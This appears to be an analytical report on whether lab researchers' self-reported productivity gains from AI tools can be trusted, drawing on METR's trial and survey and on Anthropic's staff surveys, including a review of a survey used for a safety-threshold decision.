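The developers knew how long their tasks took, since the times they reported closely matched their screen recordings. They also predicted their speed without AI well, forecasting 106 minutes for the control tasks, which took about 101. For the tasks that allowed AI, they forecast 87 minutes, far below the actual time of about 135. These actual times are calculated from the overall average of two hours and the 34% longer time for tasks with AI.

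One developer could not have noticed a 19% slowdown by comparing the time each AI task took with her own forecast for doing it by hand, because tasks vary too much. The width of the trial's confidence interval implies that a task commonly took anywhere from about half to nearly twice as long as its forecast would suggest. She would have needed about 200 tasks, half of them randomly assigned to be done by hand, for a 19% slowdown to stand out from chance by two standard errors, but the average participant completed 15.

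This explains why developers missed the slowdown, but not why they believed in a speedup. They may have kept their original opinion, since the 20% they estimated afterwards is close to the 24% they forecast before. AI may also have made the work feel easier, a real benefit that people can mistake for speed. One developer told the team that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they got something valuable from it.

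People may also judge AI by how often its suggestions look right. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a large study that matched Copilot users' survey answers with their activity logs and found that perceived productivity was strongly related to how often users accepted suggestions. Users see the benefit when they accept a suggestion, but the time they later spend repairing it is easier to forget. This doesn't prove that their perceptions were wrong, because suggestions worth accepting may also save time.

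Long practice wouldn't necessarily correct the error, because someone who has used AI for a thousand hours still does each task only once. Lab staff who now do almost everything with AI have fewer recent tasks done by hand for comparison than the developers in the trial had.

Developers sometimes underestimate their gains from AI. Freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial did, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a Copilot study, possibly the same one, whose participants did too. The freelancers had a single small task that suited the tool, and may have had little idea how long it would take without it.

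### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

The most detailed survey of people who work with recent AI tools ran from February to April 2026. METR analysed answers from 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

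METR's question about speed was how much longer people's tasks would take without AI. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months people would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

| Question | Median answer |
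|---|---|
| Speed, around March 2026 | 3 times |
| Value, around March 2026, three versions of the question | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Value in March 2025, looking back | 1.3 times |
| Value in March 2027, as a forecast | 2.5 times |

The answers to the speed question were higher, as METR had expected. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But the website may add almost nothing to her research. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer questions about productivity in terms of speed. If so, they could honestly report a fourfold gain when the gain in value is much smaller.

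Answers to the value questions were less consistent than METR had hoped. Someone who says they would have produced half the value without AI should also say that the same work would have taken about two months instead of one, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. The three measures were only moderately correlated. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since hiring a second person doesn't always double a team's output, but the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, which shows how much a median can depend on a question's wording.

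Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. Roughly 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200. People who had thought a lot about AI, or had unusual views on it, may have been more likely to finish the survey. The survey is indirect evidence about frontier labs, because METR recruited mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, its own network and X. METR recommends running a similar survey inside the major AI companies.

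METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew that the 2025 developers had overestimated their speed, so they may have lowered their answers, perhaps too far. They may also do different work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing the earlier result made their answers more accurate. If so, reading about AI's effects can change how people report their own experience.

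METR also examined the seven people who gave answers of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions.

| Result of METR's check | People |
|---|---|
| Public work showed that the person had overstated the gain | 2 |
| The account didn't match METR's sense of what agents could do | 2 |
| Agents did produce a lot, but the gain was probably in speed or quantity, not value | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 2 |

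METR confirmed none of these claims. But they were the most extreme answers, and people who report a tenfold gain may be wrong more often than people who report a doubling. METR also relied on its own judgment, which it admits leaves room for bias, and on public work, which leaves out much of a lab's output.

Looking back, survey respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. This agrees with the forecast by developers in the 2025 trial, which was centred on the same month, that they would work about 32% faster. The agreement doesn't show that the survey answers are accurate, because the trial's developers were wrong.

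METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median was 29%, which seems consistent with a large gain. But METR considers this weak evidence, because a language model estimated the salaries and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employers also receive much of the value of their employees' extra output, so an employee's offer may not reflect that value.

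### Why there is no standard correction

It would be convenient to take a figure from a lab and remove the known bias. But the 2025 trial provides only one pair of numbers for this, a reported saving of 20% and a measured increase of 19%, and different rules fit that pair equally well. Let $r$ be the time a person reports needing with AI and $t$ the time they really need, both as a share of the time without AI. The error could be a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion:

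$$t = r + 0.39 \qquad \text{or} \qquad t = \frac{1.19}{0.80}\,r \approx 1.49\,r$$

The following table is an illustration. It applies both rules to hypothetical reports and does not estimate anyone's actual speed.

| Reported speed, without AI = 1 | Reported change in time | Speed after adding 39 points | Speed if the error is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (as in the trial) | −20% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
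| 2 | −50% | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| 3 | −67% | 1.38 | 2.02 |
| 4 | −75% | 1.56 | 2.69 |

Both rules fit the trial, but they give different results for larger reported gains. Adding 39 points turns a reported doubling of speed into a gain of about 1.1 times and a reported fourfold gain into about 1.6, while the proportional rule gives about 1.3 and 2.7. Adding 39 points can't be right for very large gains, because it would limit everyone to about 2.6 times their unaided speed even if AI did the work instantly. The proportional rule sets no such limit, but nobody has tested it on a second group.

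Both rules also rest on an uncertain measurement. Across the trial's confidence interval for the slowdown, a reported doubling of speed could correspond to an actual speed of 0.92 to 1.39 times the speed without AI if the error is a fixed number of points, or 1.15 to 1.57 times if it is proportional.

METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, puts self-reported and vendor-reported gains at the top of the range and independently measured effects at the bottom, with roughly 70 percentage points between the extremes. But the reports and the measurements come from different people using different tools. METR also notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date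 from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more, so some of the gap may be real progress.

### The case for trusting insiders

Lab researchers' reports describe their own work with the tools they have now, so they don't need to be adjusted for familiarity with the code, kind of task or generation of tools. The results of a trial of open-source maintainers need all three adjustments before they apply to a lab, and the evidence for each is weak.

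Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that AI made them 50% more productive on average, and that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their gains. But it points out that the conditions that seemed to cause the trial's slowdown, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge, closely match the work its staff choose not to delegate. It suggests that its staff may have learned which tasks to give to AI, a skill it thinks the trial did not account for.

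Anthropic's interviews with 53 of its staff provide some support for this. One person wouldn't normally use Claude for a task they expected to take less than ten minutes, which makes sense when writing a prompt and checking the answer take nearly as long. Another, who knew a lot about their team's code that Claude didn't, would give up looking for the perfect prompt and do the work by hand. An engineer compared growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, which people first use only for unfamiliar routes and eventually use for their daily commute.

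Developers in the trial could also leave AI off, and they still ended up slower, which weakens the reply. Anthropic's staff also don't always choose the faster option. The more one of them looked forward to a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. That person may still have learned to delegate well, but their choices depend on what they enjoy as well as on what saves time.

A better argument for trusting insiders is that people are less likely to misjudge large gains than small ones. With as much variation between tasks as in the 2025 trial, a person who did half their tasks by hand would need about 200 tasks to notice a 19% slowdown but only about 13 to notice a doubling of speed. A researcher who says AI saves 10% or 20% is probably guessing, but one who has recently done similar work with and without AI and reports that the time fell from two days to two hours is much less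 likely to be mistaken.

Trials may also miss the people who gain most, because developers who rely heavily on AI refused to join METR's second trial. Kwa has argued that estimates of AI's effect vary too much for outside data to set an upper limit on the uplift at frontier labs, let alone one below a factor of two. His own median guess at the time was somewhat under two. His argument is a reason not to dismiss the labs' figures on the basis of the trials, but it isn't evidence that those figures are right.

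Kwa's own example also shows that a reported speedup can fall sharply once someone else analyses the data. He first cited a METR colleague who estimated that AI made him more than 30 times as fast on some days. After the analysis, Kwa said the most-helped employee was closer to 10 times as fast on his or her best days. That is still a large gain, but it applies only to one person's best days.

### The case against

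A lab researcher who says AI makes them "twice as fast" is comparing their current work with an imagined version of the same work without AI. METR considers the difficulty of answering such questions the most severe problem with surveys. Practice with AI only improves researchers' knowledge of how the work goes with AI.

Lab researchers have also shifted towards tasks that AI does well, so even an honest estimate of the speedup on their current tasks can overstate how much AI has increased the value of their work. They could instead estimate the speedup on the work they did before AI, but they will find that work harder to remember each month.

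Incentives may also raise the ratings. Anthropic sells the tool its staff are rating, many people there have built their careers on the expectation that AI will become very powerful, and colleagues may see a low estimate as a sign of poor skill with the tools. These incentives don't prove that anyone exaggerates, and enthusiasm doesn't fully explain high ratings, since Wittig and colleagues found that studies often reported positive effects on developers' work alongside negative assessments of the AI itself.

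Incentives can lower the answers too. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. A yes would have pointed towards stricter safety requirements. METR, an outside reviewer, found several features of the survey that could lower the answers, which it described in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's title and introduction stated that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest available probability was "<50%", which covers everything from near impossibility to almost even odds.

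Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above that level. Anthropic contacted them privately and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in these conversations, but found no reason in the summaries it saw to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic had meant it.

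METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey. Its experience with developer trials made it sceptical that staff give calibrated answers about AI's effects on their work, especially when asked what a model could do at best after spending little time with it. This scepticism applies to reassuring answers from a lab as much as to impressive ones.

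In the post that reported its second trial, METR called developers' reports of very high speedups potentially "quite unreliable", but was optimistic that carefully chosen questions combined with records of how people spend their time could produce useful signals.

Finally, labs decide what to publish, so an outsider who sees a striking result can't tell whether the lab also has less striking ones it left out. Two METR researchers write in a note on the economics of AI improving itself that labs released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more. METR says the accompanying paper lists what they would like to see.

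Google's chief executive has put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 25%, then 50%, then 75%. *Vibe Coding* rates these statements as low-value evidence because Google disclosed no method, and notes that a share of code is not a measure of productivity. Engineers could have AI write three quarters of their code and finish no sooner than before.

### Claims that records can check

Insiders make several kinds of claims about AI, and a lab's records can confirm some more easily than others.

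| Claim | What records can confirm | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| "I am faster" | How long the work took with AI | How long the same work would have taken without it |
| "This task was finished" | That the work exists, passes its tests and is in use | How long a person would have needed |
| "This project would not have happened" | That the project exists, and whether anyone had planned or rejected it before | What people would have done with the time instead |

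A claim that an agent finished a task is the easiest to check. A reviewer can run the code and see a month later whether anyone still uses it. The claim is more credible if the researcher named the task in advance, because otherwise people can report successes and forget failures. According to gentic.news, a news site summarising Anthropic's figures, Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points. To interpret a figure like this, an outsider needs to know who judged success and whether staff handed over the same kinds of tasks throughout.

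Confirming that an agent completed a task is not enough to measure uplift. If an agent completes overnight an experiment that would have taken a researcher a day, she saves most of that day, unless she needs a day to check the result. In that case she saves nothing, but the record of the finished task looks the same.

When researchers say a project wouldn't have happened without AI, they are describing AI's effect on what people choose to do. How much this adds to uplift in value depends on how useful the extra work is. People often leave work undone because it isn't worth much, so these claims are weaker evidence than they may sound. A lab could check by searching its old planning documents for the project. If a team had proposed it several times and dropped it for lack of staff, AI probably did enable something valuable. If nobody had mentioned it before, it may be low-value work that someone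 did only because AI made it easy. The documents would be an incomplete record, because researchers don't write down every idea they reject.

Lab researchers' claims that AI makes them faster are the ones forecasters most want and the hardest to verify. Testing these claims requires a comparison with work done without AI, and a lab where everyone uses AI has very few records of such work.

### Making reports easier to check

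METR recommends that labs define more carefully what they are asking about, and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or staff who study productivity how much more valuable their employees' work has become, because they are closer to experts on whether spending on AI pays off. A manager who has watched the same team for three years can compare its results before and after agents arrived, and has less reason than the team members to defend their skill with the tools.

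Managers could still be wrong. They see results but not the work behind them, and they may rely on the number of pull requests, which can double without a similar rise in value. Many also chose or promoted the tools. Their views are probably a useful second opinion, and a lab would learn most by asking them separately from their teams and publishing any disagreement.

METR would also like to test how much people value AI by taking it away for a month from some of those who name a price. That would give respondents a reason to answer realistically, and it would give a few people recent experience of working without AI. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Respondents who forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027 can then report the gain they think they got, although a match would show only that their answers are consistent.

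Labs could also ask staff which tasks AI helps with most. Developers in the 2025 trial were better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at judging its average effect, so staff reports may be a reasonable guide for choosing tasks for a small trial.

Outside evaluators could check claims against records that labs don't publish. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator with access to task histories, survey answers and computing budgets could see whether the researchers who report the largest gains also produce more useful work, and whether the lab has published a fair sample of its results.

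The value of outside review depends on the evaluators' access and their freedom to publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it received the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review. METR still found that Anthropic's public description of the survey was inaccurate, and expected the company to correct it.

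A lab can also compare what its staff report with how fast its models improve. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. It also concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Four months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had reported a median fourfold gain in output with an earlier model.

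Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, but Anthropic concluded that it was not building AI even twice as fast. Both could be true, because human code review was already a constraint at the company and experiments also need computing power. The researchers could also have overstated their gains, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Anthropic also had an incentive to reach its conclusion, because crossing the twofold threshold would have made it harder to argue that the model posed little risk. Still, the pace of development is closer than individual output to the quantity that matters to a forecaster.
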